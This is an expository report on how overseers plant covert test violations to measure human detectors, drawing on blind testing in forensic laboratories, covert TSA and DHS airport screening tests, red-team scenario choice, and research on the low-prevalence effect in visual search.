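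Suppose an examiner receives 100 pairs of bullets, each pair fired from the same gun. On an ordinary day he gives a definite answer for 80 pairs, says "I can't tell" for the rest, and gets 8 of the 80 wrong. When he knows it is a test, he gives a definite answer for 50 and gets 2 wrong. If only definite answers count, his error rate falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but he finds 48 matches instead of 72. An overseer therefore has to decide how to score "I can't tell" before she can say whether the declared test makes him look better or worse than he usually is.

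The Houston result comes from 11 examiners, only three of whom recognised tests. Recognition was unplanned, so the recognised cases may have differed from the others in ways that also made them harder to judge. Max Guyll, a psychologist, told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions from these data. The journal that published the paper had opened an investigation by March 2026. Peter Stout, who heads the Houston centre, thinks something does change when examiners know they are being tested, but doubts that the result applies to the roughly 900 examiners in the country.

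A broader comparison, between casework and declared studies, also has a weakness, because much of the difference may come from the difficulty of the samples. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), firearms examiners said they reached an inconclusive result in 20 per cent of their casework, while in declared studies, according to Undark, the share has exceeded 50 per cent. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Houston's blind cases, 40.3 per cent of the comparisons with a definite true answer were inconclusive, although most of the examiners did not know that the cases were staged. Houston had deliberately included damaged bullets and guns that mark bullets poorly.

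### How a staged case enters a laboratory

Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain how staged cases enter Houston's forensic laboratory. For a drink-driving case, a member of the quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, invents a driver. She takes the name from a website that generates fake ones, the street address from an online map, and the case number from the police department's records system. She buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, peels the supplier's label off the tubes and packs them in the kit that police officers use. The kit goes to the police property room and then to the laboratory with that day's real kits. The analyst passes if the concentration he reports agrees with the supplier's figure within the measurement's uncertainty.

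Most other evidence needs a request from a police officer. Several officers have allowed the quality division to file requests under their names. The division tells the officer each time it does so, because an analyst who called with a question would otherwise find out that the officer had never heard of the case.

By 2018 the centre aimed to make staged cases about 5 per cent of each section's work, which meant 30 a month for seized drugs, 14 for toxicology and 1 for firearms. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018 the quality division submitted 973 staged cases, and the laboratory completed 901 of them. In 40 of the 901, a second firearms examiner knowingly took part in a check without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The other 861 were meant to pass for ordinary work, and analysts recognised 51 of them as tests.

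| Kind of case | Completed | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The quality division rated all 901 results satisfactory, but "satisfactory" doesn't mean "correct". An inconclusive firearms comparison counts as satisfactory if the examiner followed the standards of the field, and an analyst who develops no fingerprints on an object passes if he used the right techniques in the right order. For the 810 staged cases that nobody recognised, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate below 0.4 per cent only if every satisfactory result were correct.

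In the 51 firearms cases that Neuman and colleagues studied, which run to June 2021, no examiner matched bullets or cartridge cases from different guns or ruled out a true match. But when the items came from different guns, examiners reported "inconclusive" 74 per cent of the time, a result that would do little to clear a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet.

The reviews also found two faults in procedure. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on a form that came with some drugs, so nobody ordered the work. The centre added a third person to check the box. In the other, an analyst captured only parts of the text messages on a phone, and the centre rewrote its instructions. A declared test of chemical analysis would not have revealed the missed box, because the sample in such a test goes straight to the analyst without the usual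 paperwork. In a hospital laboratory, Glenn and Hathaway (1979) found that disguised samples gave about the same chemical results as declared ones but exposed lost reports, clerical errors and mislabelled specimens. Blind tests can therefore be worth running even where analysts take the same care with disguised and declared samples.

### Whether the staff can tell

Analysts know their ordinary cases well enough that they sometimes notice when one is a test. Houston's toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, and the quality division then began writing with the non-dominant hand. Two drug analysts at neighbouring desks realised that their samples produced almost identical spectra. A fingerprint analyst found prints on a crowbar in places where nobody would hold one. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun smelled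 familiar, although she had never handled it.

The centre gives a gift card to any analyst who spots a staged case and explains how they recognised it, while an analyst who wrongly reports a real case as staged owes a dollar. Without the reward, analysts might have kept quiet about tests they recognised, and the quality division would have counted those results as blind. Even with it, the count of 51 is a minimum, because an analyst may suspect a test and not report it.

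The Netherlands Forensic Institute had its firearms examiners fill in a questionnaire after every case, real or staged, about whether they thought it was a test (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018, *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*). A member of the Dutch national police fired 137 cartridges from 40 pistols and made up 21 tests from the spent casings. He corroded some in salt water and had a vehicle drive over others, because evidence from the street often arrives in that state. Various police agencies then submitted the tests as real cases over two years. The examiners knew that tests might come.

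| Examiner's answer | 21 tests | 779 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| A test | 3 | 8 |
| A real case | 7 | 382 |
| Didn't know | 10 | 380 |
| No valid answer | 1 | 9 |

Kerkhoff and colleagues report that the examiners could not distinguish 18 of the tests from real cases, including ten about which they were unsure and one without a valid questionnaire. The examiners were also unsure about half of their real cases, so their uncertainty about the tests was not unusual. Still, they had some ability to recognize tests. They suspected 11 cases of being tests and were right about 3, whereas 11 cases picked at random would usually have included none, because real cases outnumbered tests 37 to 1.

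The seven tests that the examiners took for real all seemed to come from Caribbean islands with constitutional ties to the Netherlands. None of the 13 tests that seemed to come from elsewhere fooled an examiner. The examiners did not expect anyone to route a test through the islands, and the researchers had prepared a mock invoice for one island. An overseer who wants her tests to pass as ordinary work could also send them through a channel that nobody suspects, but if she used only that channel, she would learn less about the others.

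The examiners reached 53 conclusions about which cartridge cases came from the same pistol, and none was misleading. However, several conclusions came from the same test and may have shared a cause of error. If we count only the 18 tests that nobody recognised as tests, the upper limit on the rate of misleading results is about 15 per cent.

### What "double-blind" leaves open

A "double-blind" test can be one that the tested party knows about. The GT200 test in the Mexican ballroom was double-blind in the medical sense, because neither the operator nor the experimenter beside him knew the answer, though both knew that a test was under way. Some firearms researchers use the term in the same way. Others, including Kerkhoff and Stoel in an earlier study of ten tests, have used it for tests that the examiners believed were casework.

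For the 2018 study, Kerkhoff and colleagues dropped the term and called their tests "part-declared blind". The examiners knew that they might receive tests but not which cases were tests, while the police agencies that submitted them knew the answers. The two sides communicated only through a written request and a written report, so the agencies had little chance to reveal anything. Analysts in Houston's programme also know that any case might be a test. Its results show how they perform with that knowledge, which could differ from how they would perform if they had never heard of the programme.

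A reader who sees "double-blind" in a report should check separately whether the people tested knew it was a test, whether they knew the answer, and whether anyone they dealt with knew the answer.

### Tip-offs

Even a perfectly disguised test is useless if the guards know about it. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen the plans for a test. In 2006 staff at US airports received a warning about covert tests.

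A tip-off does more damage than a badly disguised sample. A sample with suspiciously neat handwriting spoils one result, and the analyst who notices may collect a gift card for saying so. A warning can spoil a whole series, and the guards who received it have every reason to keep quiet. If a share *q* of the probes has leaked and the guards catch all of those, the overseer will measure a detection probability of

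*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*,

where *d* is the true one. With half the probes leaked and a true detection probability of 60 per cent, she measures 80 per cent. More probes will not correct the figure if they leak at the same rate. They will only make her more confident in it.

The practical defence is to tell fewer people. A small group, the control team, knows that a test is under way and can stop it. In Houston this is mainly the quality division, and since 2017 the laboratory's records system has been able to hide from everyone else which cases are staged. Some outsiders still have to know, such as the officer whose name is on the request. Paperwork can also reveal a test. One Houston examiner recognised a fingerprint case as a test because the log of everyone who had handled the item listed the quality division.

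Kerkhoff and colleagues reduced the number of firearms examiners who helped plan the tests from three in their earlier study to one. He tried to avoid cases of the relevant kind, but a colleague asked him for a second opinion on one that turned out to be a test, and he suspected it was a test when he gave his opinion. The researchers could allow for this because they knew exactly who had been told. An overseer who keeps a list of who was told before each probe can do the same, and can check whether the probes that many people knew about had a suspiciously high catch rate.

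### Cost and morale

Peterson and Gaensslen piloted blind testing on DNA laboratories that had agreed in advance that they might be tested. A laboratory recognised one of the first ten tests, and two were never completed, one because of a backlog and one because of a misunderstanding with the police. They estimated that one blind test a year in each of 150 laboratories would cost a total of $220,000 to $1.51 million. That is roughly $1,500 to $10,000 per test, or 7 to 50 times the price of a declared test. Their advisory panel called such a programme possible but not practicable, and recommended postponing it.

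Houston's costs are much lower. In 2018 the centre spent about $30,000 on supplies for staged cases, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on declared tests from outside suppliers. It paid nothing for confiscated drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. Labour is the larger expense, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time staff. If each costs $100,000 a year (an assumed figure) and the centre meets its target of 71 staged cases a month, each case costs about $270.

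The two estimates are for different kinds of testing. Peterson and Gaensslen priced a national programme in which outsiders would have to fool each laboratory once or twice a year with a carefully manufactured crime. Houston's testers work inside the organisation, have access to police systems and send hundreds of mostly simple cases. The high volume makes each test cheap. A laboratory with five analysts would have trouble justifying two full-time testers.

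The panel also worried that police officers would have to deceive laboratories and that staged profiles might end up in the national DNA database. Houston keeps its staged profiles out of the national database by using DNA from staff volunteers and purchased samples, whose profiles it already holds on an internal list. Its analysts know that the programme exists, and those who spot a test can win a reward. Hundl and colleagues report that the reward made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme, and they credit the staff's engagement with much of its success. Neuman and colleagues add that the results give examiners more confidence in court. These accounts come from people who run the programme, and the analysts might describe it less warmly. Still, they show that a laboratory can deceive its staff every week for years and keep the programme running.

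Declared tests remain useful because they are cheap and because failing one is informative. After the GT200 failed a declared test, for example, nobody needed to test it again in secret. But passing a declared test shows only what the staff can do when they try.

What Peterson and Gaensslen call random reanalysis also measures everyday performance without staging anything, which counts against the claim that only blind tests can do so. An outside expert picks finished cases at random, audits the work and, where there is reason to, tests the evidence again. The analyst cannot have taken special care, because nobody had chosen the case when he worked on it. The panel preferred this to staged cases as simpler and cheaper. It works only where the evidence survives, but more than 90 per cent of the laboratories surveyed kept the original specimen, the extracted DNA or both. Its weakness is that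 nobody knows the right answer in advance, so agreement between the expert and the analyst may mean only that both made the same mistake.

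## Whether the planted violation resembles real cheating

A secret probe measures how well the detector catches the kind of breach the overseer chose to stage. Suppose the northern regulator always sends crates without tags, no guard ever recognises a probe, and the gates catch 95 in 100. She now has a good estimate of how often the gates catch untagged crates, but smugglers may prefer crates with expired permits, of which the gates catch 90 in 100, or crates with tags copied from legal ones, of which they catch only 10 in 100.

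The gates therefore have three detection probabilities, and any single figure for the whole detector is an average that depends on the mix of breaches. If each kind of breach makes up a share *w* of the total and the detector catches it with probability *d*, the overall detection probability is

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃.

The detection rate the overseer measures depends on the mix of crates she sends. If she sends equal numbers of all three kinds, she measures 65 per cent, and if she sends only crates without tags, she measures 95 per cent. Outside the test, the cheats choose the mix, and those who discover that copied tags work will use them. The true detection rate will then fall towards 10 per cent. Sending another thousand crates without tags would make her more certain of the 95 per cent figure, but it would not help her measure the detection rate for copied tags.

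### Routine and adversarial probes

A routine probe checks whether staff follow existing procedures by staging a breach that those procedures should catch. In an adversarial probe, a red team has permission to act as a real cheat would and looks for the weakest point. This resembles vulnerability research, except that the red team can repeat a successful breach enough times to estimate how often it works.

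GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes two offices of the US Transportation Security Administration that sent undercover testers to airports with guns or simulated bombs. The Security Operations office tested only whether screening officers followed the standard procedures correctly. The Inspection office also tested the procedures themselves and the machines, and based its scenarios on current intelligence about terrorist methods. It ran 280 tests of one scenario at larger airports in fiscal year 2016 to see whether certain assembled explosive devices could get through the checkpoint in carry-on bags.

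An overseer who wants to test her officers has to choose an item that the procedure can catch, because otherwise she learns nothing about an officer who misses it. But if all her probes are of this kind, she can't find out which items would get past an officer who does everything right. Routine probes measure whether staff follow their instructions, so a checkpoint can get an excellent score even if its instructions have a serious gap.

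Adversarial probes test whether someone who is trying to get through can do so, and where. The lowest detection rate they find is roughly an upper limit on the detection probability at the weakest point, because the red team may have overlooked something even weaker. It is not an average over all breaches. But picking out the worst result exaggerates the problem if each scenario was tested only a few times. For example, if a detector catches 80 per cent of breaches in every one of ten scenarios, and the red team tries each scenario five times, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one scenario will show two catches or fewer. A careful red team therefore repeats its most alarming scenario with fresh probes before it reports a rate.

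An overseer learns more from the detection rates for careless and deliberate breaches together than from either alone. Of 100 breaches at the warehouse gates, say 90 are careless mistakes, of which the guards catch 90 per cent, and 10 are deliberate, of which they catch 10 per cent. The guards catch 82 breaches and miss 18. Nine of those 18 are deliberate, although only a tenth of all breaches were. A regulator who collects a small fee on each crate might be satisfied with 82 per cent, but one who is trying to stop explosives from leaving the warehouse would care almost entirely about the nine deliberate breaches the guards missed.

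### The inspector general's airport tests

The best-known adversarial tests took place at American airports, where testers working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, tried to get mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners. They succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, according to the ABC News report *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015). One tester set off the metal detector, but the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

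The figure of 67 came from unnamed officials who had attended briefings on the results. In November the inspector general, John Roth, told a House committee what he could say in public. In his written statement, *TSA* (Roth, 2015), he said that the results were classified Secret and called them "disappointing and troubling". His auditors had run multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and the results were consistent across all eight. He attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were missing.

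ABC wrote of red teams at dozens of airports, while Roth spoke of auditors at eight, and his account should carry more weight because he ran the tests. Only press reports give the count of 67 out of 70, although nothing in Roth's description makes it implausible. Even if the count is right, nobody outside government knows which items the auditors carried or how many kinds there were. The count doesn't mean that screeners miss 95 per cent of the pocket knives that passengers forget to take out of their bags.

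In earlier covert tests, Roth's office found significant weaknesses in body scanners in 2011, in the doors and gates that protect secure areas in 2012, and in checked-baggage screening in 2014. The baggage tests showed no improvement since 2009, even though the government had spent more than $550 million in the meantime. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth told a House subcommittee that the latest failures had not surprised TSA, because its internal tests had produced similar results.

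After the 2015 tests, TSA opened a training academy for screening officers and changed its procedures. The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quote a source familiar with the classified report, who said screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When ABC asked whether the failure rate was 80 per cent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." DHS confirmed only that the inspectors had found weaknesses in all three areas and made eight recommendations, which TSA accepted.

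The same source called the result an improvement on 2015. Screening may have improved, but the fall in the miss rate from 95 to about 80 per cent does not show that it did. If the auditors had carried a larger share of easily recognised items in 2017, the rate would have fallen without any change at the checkpoint. To measure progress, an overseer has to repeat at least some of the earlier scenarios exactly.

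### Whether red teams know too much

Officials have objected that covert testers are unrealistically good. John Pistole, then head of TSA, told a House hearing in 2013 that the agency's red team were "super terrorists". He said they knew the screening procedures exactly and could hide items in ways that even the best terrorists could not. TSA wrote on its blog that year that testers often made their tests as difficult as possible. If only someone with inside knowledge can get a bomb through, a high miss rate against insiders is weak evidence that screeners would miss the attackers the public is likely to face.

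Pistole was talking about TSA's own testers, two years before the inspector general's result became public. That result is harder to dismiss this way, because Roth said his testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". They were not quite ordinary members of the public, since their office had been testing airports covertly for years. But if Roth's description is fair, getting through a checkpoint in 2015 did not require special knowledge or training.

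Using testers who know the procedures can also be defended, because a capable adversary may learn the same things. About 1.8 million passengers a day see the screening, and every former officer knows how it works. In a blog post, TSA justified difficult tests on the grounds that "the adversary innovates". One attacker who gets through airport screening can cause a catastrophe, so even a small chance that an attacker is well informed makes the results from informed testers important.

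The objection still has some force, because a tester can be harder to catch than a real attacker for reasons other than knowledge. An auditor with a dummy bomb does not expect to die or go to prison, so he may look calmer. Roth recalls that in 1999 a US customs officer thought Ahmed Ressam was behaving oddly and had his car searched, which exposed a plot to bomb Los Angeles airport. A calm auditor would have given that officer less to notice. However, nerves are an unreliable sign. Roth also notes that GAO reviewed more than 400 studies in 2013 and concluded that the behavioural signs TSA officers looked for might not identify dangerous passengers.

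An overseer can test how much inside knowledge matters by giving one group of testers only what a frequent traveller would know, giving another group the written procedures, and sending both through with the same kind of item. If both groups get through equally often, inside knowledge makes no difference and the objection fails. If the detector catches 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, her security depends on keeping the procedures secret, and she can then ask how many people have already read them.

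### Tests that airports ran on themselves

For years, screeners did better on TSA's own routine tests than on tests by outsiders. Staff at each airport organised the routine tests and recruited people to play passengers. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the same tests, and the screeners did worse. GAO reported in September 2016 that TSA had concluded its earlier results were unreliable and probably too high.

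Both sets of tests used the same scenarios, so the choice of breach cannot explain the difference. TSA officials suspected that the tests had not stayed secret. In *How Not to Red Team*, Micah Zenko, a security researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes GAO's finding that officials at seven of the ten airports it contacted had trouble finding people the screeners would not recognise. One small airport resorted to new employees, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. Zenko adds that testers who feel a professional bond with the screeners may want them to succeed and unintentionally give themselves away. He argues that testers should be independent of the people they test and behave like a motivated adversary.

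TSA then set up a permanent comparison. Airport staff continued to run most of the tests, but about 30 people in six headquarters teams travelled the country and repeated some of the same scenarios. Program managers trusted the headquarters results more because those testers had no connection with the airports. If the two detection rates differed by more than a set number of percentage points, the managers suspected that something was wrong with the airport's tests.

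GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three half-years, the headquarters teams measured lower detection rates at checkpoints than the airport teams did, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit. The rates are classified. In checked-baggage tests, the two kinds of team got results close enough to satisfy TSA. One likely reason is that an officer who screens checked bags never sees the tester and so can't recognise him.

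GAO's auditors found other ways officers could learn of a test. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them, and staff said this was routine. At another, an officer said he and his colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every airport-run test that the auditors watched but failed many of those run by headquarters.

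The tests differed in their dummy bombs as well as in their secrecy. About 80 airport teams built their own dummies from a standard kit and locally bought items, so some may have been easier to spot than others. Under either explanation, the airport figures are unsuitable for comparing airports. Yet TSA reported them every quarter to the White House budget office as a measure of how well its officers detected threats. In October 2018, it told the budget office that it was reviewing the figures' quality and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

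Inspection had also had trouble with testers being recognized, because some kept returning to the same airports. It redesigned its tests in 2016. Statisticians now chose airports at random, and specialists at headquarters built the dummy items and hid them the same way each time. Each tester had a cover story for the journey. The airport's security director learned of the tests only just before they began. Testers went through several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because word would spread once officers at one checkpoint knew about the test. Inspection also wrote down in advance which results it would discard.

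GAO examined two of Inspection's reports from this period and judged their information sound. Although Inspection is less independent than the inspector general because it is part of the agency it tests, Roth's remark about TSA's internal results suggests that an agency can uncover its own failures. In July 2018 TSA began transferring all its covert testing to Inspection.

Neither the airport teams nor the headquarters teams were good at explaining why officers failed. For every miss, they had to choose one of three causes: the officer didn't know what to do, did it badly, or didn't think it important enough. Headquarters testers told GAO they chose one particular cause by default after ruling out the other two. A separate DHS evaluation in 2017 found that testers were unsure what the three causes meant. The choice matters because an officer who doesn't know the procedure needs training,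 while one who knows it but thinks it unimportant probably needs something else.

### Choosing scenarios by risk

An airport has far more possible breaches than any overseer can stage, so she needs a way to choose among them. DHS asks its agencies to consider three things when they assess a risk. Threat is how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack, given what he wants and is able to do. Vulnerability is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the harm a successful attack would cause. In the simplest version, the overseer multiplies the three to get an expected loss.

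A checkpoint's vulnerability to an attack is largely its miss rate, which the probe measures. The overseer therefore learns most from a scenario in which the threat and consequence are high and the miss rate is uncertain. Inspection chose its scenarios roughly this way. Its officials told GAO that they started from intelligence about likely attacks and required every scenario to be one that would kill people if real. They generally did not test weaknesses they already understood well. These are reasonable ways to choose a limited number of tests, but they are another reason not to read Inspection's detection rates as averages for the whole checkpoint.

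Security Operations relied mainly on its managers' judgement about which procedures officers often got wrong, and did not consult TSA's own risk assessment. The 2016 assessment described 20 possible attacks through the expedited lanes for passengers whom TSA considers low-risk, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. The items that its testers carried through checkpoints did not match the threats in the assessment either.

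The managers replied that they wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures. This is a fair aim for routine probes, because an officer who does poor pat-downs needs training whether or not terrorists are planning to exploit them. But the detection rate from such tests is weak evidence of how well the checkpoint would handle the attacks TSA considered most likely. GAO recommended that Security Operations give more weight to risk when choosing scenarios, and that both offices record the reasons for their choices. Those records would also help outsiders interpret the detection rate by showing which kinds of breach it covers.

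A risk assessment is still a guess about what adversaries will do. Roth warned against relying too heavily on intelligence, pointing out that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers had been unknown to the intelligence agencies. An overseer can protect herself against a bad guess by dividing her probes into sets. She might repeat one set unchanged every year to show trends, base a second on the latest risk assessment, and choose a third at random from everything she could stage.

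### From a finding to a repair

When an officer misses a dummy bomb, the testers promptly review the result with the officer and a supervisor, and US law bars the officer from that screening task until he completes remedial training. But if a scanner or a badly written procedure caused the miss, retraining one officer will not stop the next from missing the same item.

In 2015 TSA created a process for these wider problems. Inspection submits a weakness to a central office, which passes it to one of two committees of officials from across the agency. The committee finds an office to take responsibility. That office draws up and carries out a plan, and the committee closes the case once it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Inspection sometimes then tests again to see whether the fix works.

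By September 2018 Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses, three of them related to passenger or baggage screening. TSA had closed one of the nine, two years after Inspection submitted it, because the relevant office had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Three of them had waited four, five and seven months before any office took responsibility. Repairs to two others had stalled for more than two years, which officials attributed partly to changes of leadership and staff. The process set no deadlines for intermediate steps and did not specify who should intervene when a case stalled. Inspection did help other offices put temporary measures in place while some cases were still open.

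Findings from the airport-run tests were even easier to ignore. GAO reported in 2016 that headquarters sent recommendations to the airports but neither required them to act nor tracked whether they did. Zenko calls testing without mandatory repairs pointless and thinks that a test whose results people ignore can be worse than no test. That goes a little too far, since a local director may act on a recommendation voluntarily. But an agency that doesn't act on its findings has paid to compile a list of attacks that work, and has to keep that list secret until they stop working.

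In early 2016 TSA combined results from its own covert tests and the inspector general's, and found that X-ray operators had repeatedly failed to recognise certain kinds of object, a pattern nobody could have seen in a single airport's results. It tried having passengers take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags, to give operators a clearer image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA introduced the procedure nationwide. But GAO found in 2019 that Security Operations still did not routinely analyse its results for the whole country.

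In July 2025 DHS began to let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Auditors working for the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, carried out the most recent known round of covert checkpoint tests, and on 26 August he sent an urgent letter about one finding to Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security. Press reports say that some body scanners could not screen shoes effectively. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding Top Secret in September and restricted it to 13 people. Seven of them worked for DHS, but the list did not include the leaders of TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem.

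Cuffari issued his final report in November 2025, and the department had 90 days to state whether it agreed and what it would do. Noem told lawmakers under oath that it had already carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari wrote in a memo of 4 March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this. However, *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, reproduces a letter in which Duckworth reminds TSA's acting head of her own testimony that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it. Both accounts could be true if the report omitted the restricted finding, but neither source says that it did.

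The auditors ran the tests independently of TSA, but the department controlled who could read their findings. Routine tests of whether officers followed the new rule would not have exposed the problem, because officers who let passengers keep their shoes on were following it. CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* reported that passengers were still keeping their shoes on in September 2026. In the same report, TSA's administrator, David Cummins, said the agency was doing "a much better job" of detecting threats and credited new technology and several layers of security.

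## How planted violations change the attention and incentives of those who watch

A guard who catches a planted violation every week may search differently from one who has found nothing for a year. If the overseer pays him for each catch, he also has a reason to search that a flat wage did not give him. Planted violations can therefore improve a guard's performance as well as measure it. But an overseer who plants many of them changes that performance, so her results no longer measure how well the guard detected violations before.

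### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, in displays meant to resemble X-ray images of luggage. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one display in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. (Prevalence is the share of displays that contain a target.)

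In real screening, targets are often even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

Some of the misses in the laboratory happened because people who answer "nothing there" a hundred times in a row start to press the button before they have finished looking. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people who could take back their last answer corrected many of these mistakes. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in harder searches, rarity increases misses even when people can correct their answers. It also cites a 2013 study by Wolfe and others that found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

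Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of experienced radiologists at a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session in which half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in daily practice than in this session, about 30 per cent according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The radiologists in the later session presumably knew they were in a study, so extra care may explain part of the difference.

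If guards at the warehouse gates behave like these searchers, their chance of detecting a violation depends on how often people cheat. A regulator who deters most smugglers may find that her guards become worse at catching the rest. She cannot assume that a detection rate measured when smuggling was common still holds once it is rare.

### More catches or just more alarms

Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people usually catch fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they require more evidence before reporting a target. If so, planting extra targets might only make them require less evidence.

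Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. Suppose a screener forms an impression of how suspicious each bag looks and stops every bag that scores above a threshold. The scores of harmless bags follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of dangerous bags follow the same curve shifted up to an average of 2. The distance between the averages is the screener's sensitivity, written *d*′. An overseer can calculate it from the hit rate *H* (the share of dangerous bags he stops) and the false-alarm rate *F*:

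*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a rate into the matching position on the bell curve.

| Screener | Dangerous bags caught | Harmless bags stopped | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Quicker to raise alarms | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Better at telling bags apart | 84% | 7% | 2.5 |

An overseer who counts only the probes caught can't tell the last two screeners apart. At a checkpoint that handles 10,000 bags a day, the quicker one stops about 900 more harmless bags than the better one. Those extra stops may be worthwhile to catch a bomb, but they aren't an improvement in skill.

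Chen and Howe describe how, in 2007, Wolfe and others tried to counteract the low-prevalence effect. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2 per cent of which contained a target, and received no feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these. Half the images in the bursts contained a target, and people learned after each answer whether it was right. The miss rate for the rare targets fell to the rate in the bursts, but false alarms rose, and *d*′ stayed about the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the bursts as the only success among the seven remedies the researchers tried.

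In later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who look for cancer cells under a microscope, bursts again made both groups more willing to raise the alarm, but this time their sensitivity (*d*′) also increased. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only in tasks where rarity had reduced it. The benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe wanted a longer-lasting effect, so they planted targets throughout the work. Their volunteers searched noisy images for a letter T, which appeared in 4 per cent of the images. Under one arrangement, modelled on breast screening in Victoria, Australia, two people viewed each image and a third settled disagreements. Under the other, one person viewed each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a T, which raised the share of images with a T to 44 per cent. The volunteers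 knew about the added images and received feedback on them.

With planted targets, the volunteers took an average of 23 seconds to declare an image empty, compared with 14 seconds without them. The researchers put the odds at about 9 to 1 that the volunteers also caught a larger share of the real targets, but at 6 to 1 that their false-alarm rate was higher, and at only 3 to 1 that their sensitivity (*d*′) was. In a second experiment with blurred discs, which looked more like tumours, planted targets raised both hits and false alarms and left sensitivity about the same.

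The volunteers were young adults with no medical training, and the experiments compared planted targets with having a second person look. They therefore show that a screening service that already pays for two readers should not expect to gain by replacing one of them with planted targets, but they don't show that planted targets are useless.

### Fake bombs on the screen

Airports can plant targets without sending anyone to the checkpoint. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, he sees a message that the threat was fake, and if he lets the bag through, he sees a message that he missed it. The airport gets a steady count of hits and misses, and the screener gets feedback that ordinary work rarely provides, because nobody tells him about the real weapons he missed. But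 the method tests only whether he recognises a threat on the screen, not whether anyone would then find the weapon in the bag.

The experiments with bursts suggest that frequent fake threats with feedback would reduce misses, partly or wholly because screeners become more willing to raise the alarm. An airport could check this by comparing how many harmless bags its screeners stop before and after it introduces the fakes. If that number rises along with the hits, the airport should calculate *d*′ before concluding that the software has made screeners better at telling threats from harmless bags.

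It takes many fakes to make targets common. If one in 1,000 bags contains a weapon, adding one fake raises the prevalence to only 0.2 per cent. The airport would need 99 fakes per 1,000 bags to reach 10 per cent, and 439 to match the 44 per cent in Chen and Howe's experiments.

An overseer therefore has to decide whether to measure attention or change it. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 mammograms over nine months so that cancers would not become noticeably more common in the radiologists' work. An overseer who wants to know the everyday miss rate should plant violations just as sparingly. If she wants her guards to be more alert, she should plant violations often and tell the guards which ones they missed, but the detection rate she then measures will apply only while she keeps doing this.

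### Guards who learn what the overseer plants

People also adjust to how often they meet each kind of target. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff analysed data from a game in which players screen virtual luggage for 78 forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Mitroff concluded that players gave low priority to the rarest items.

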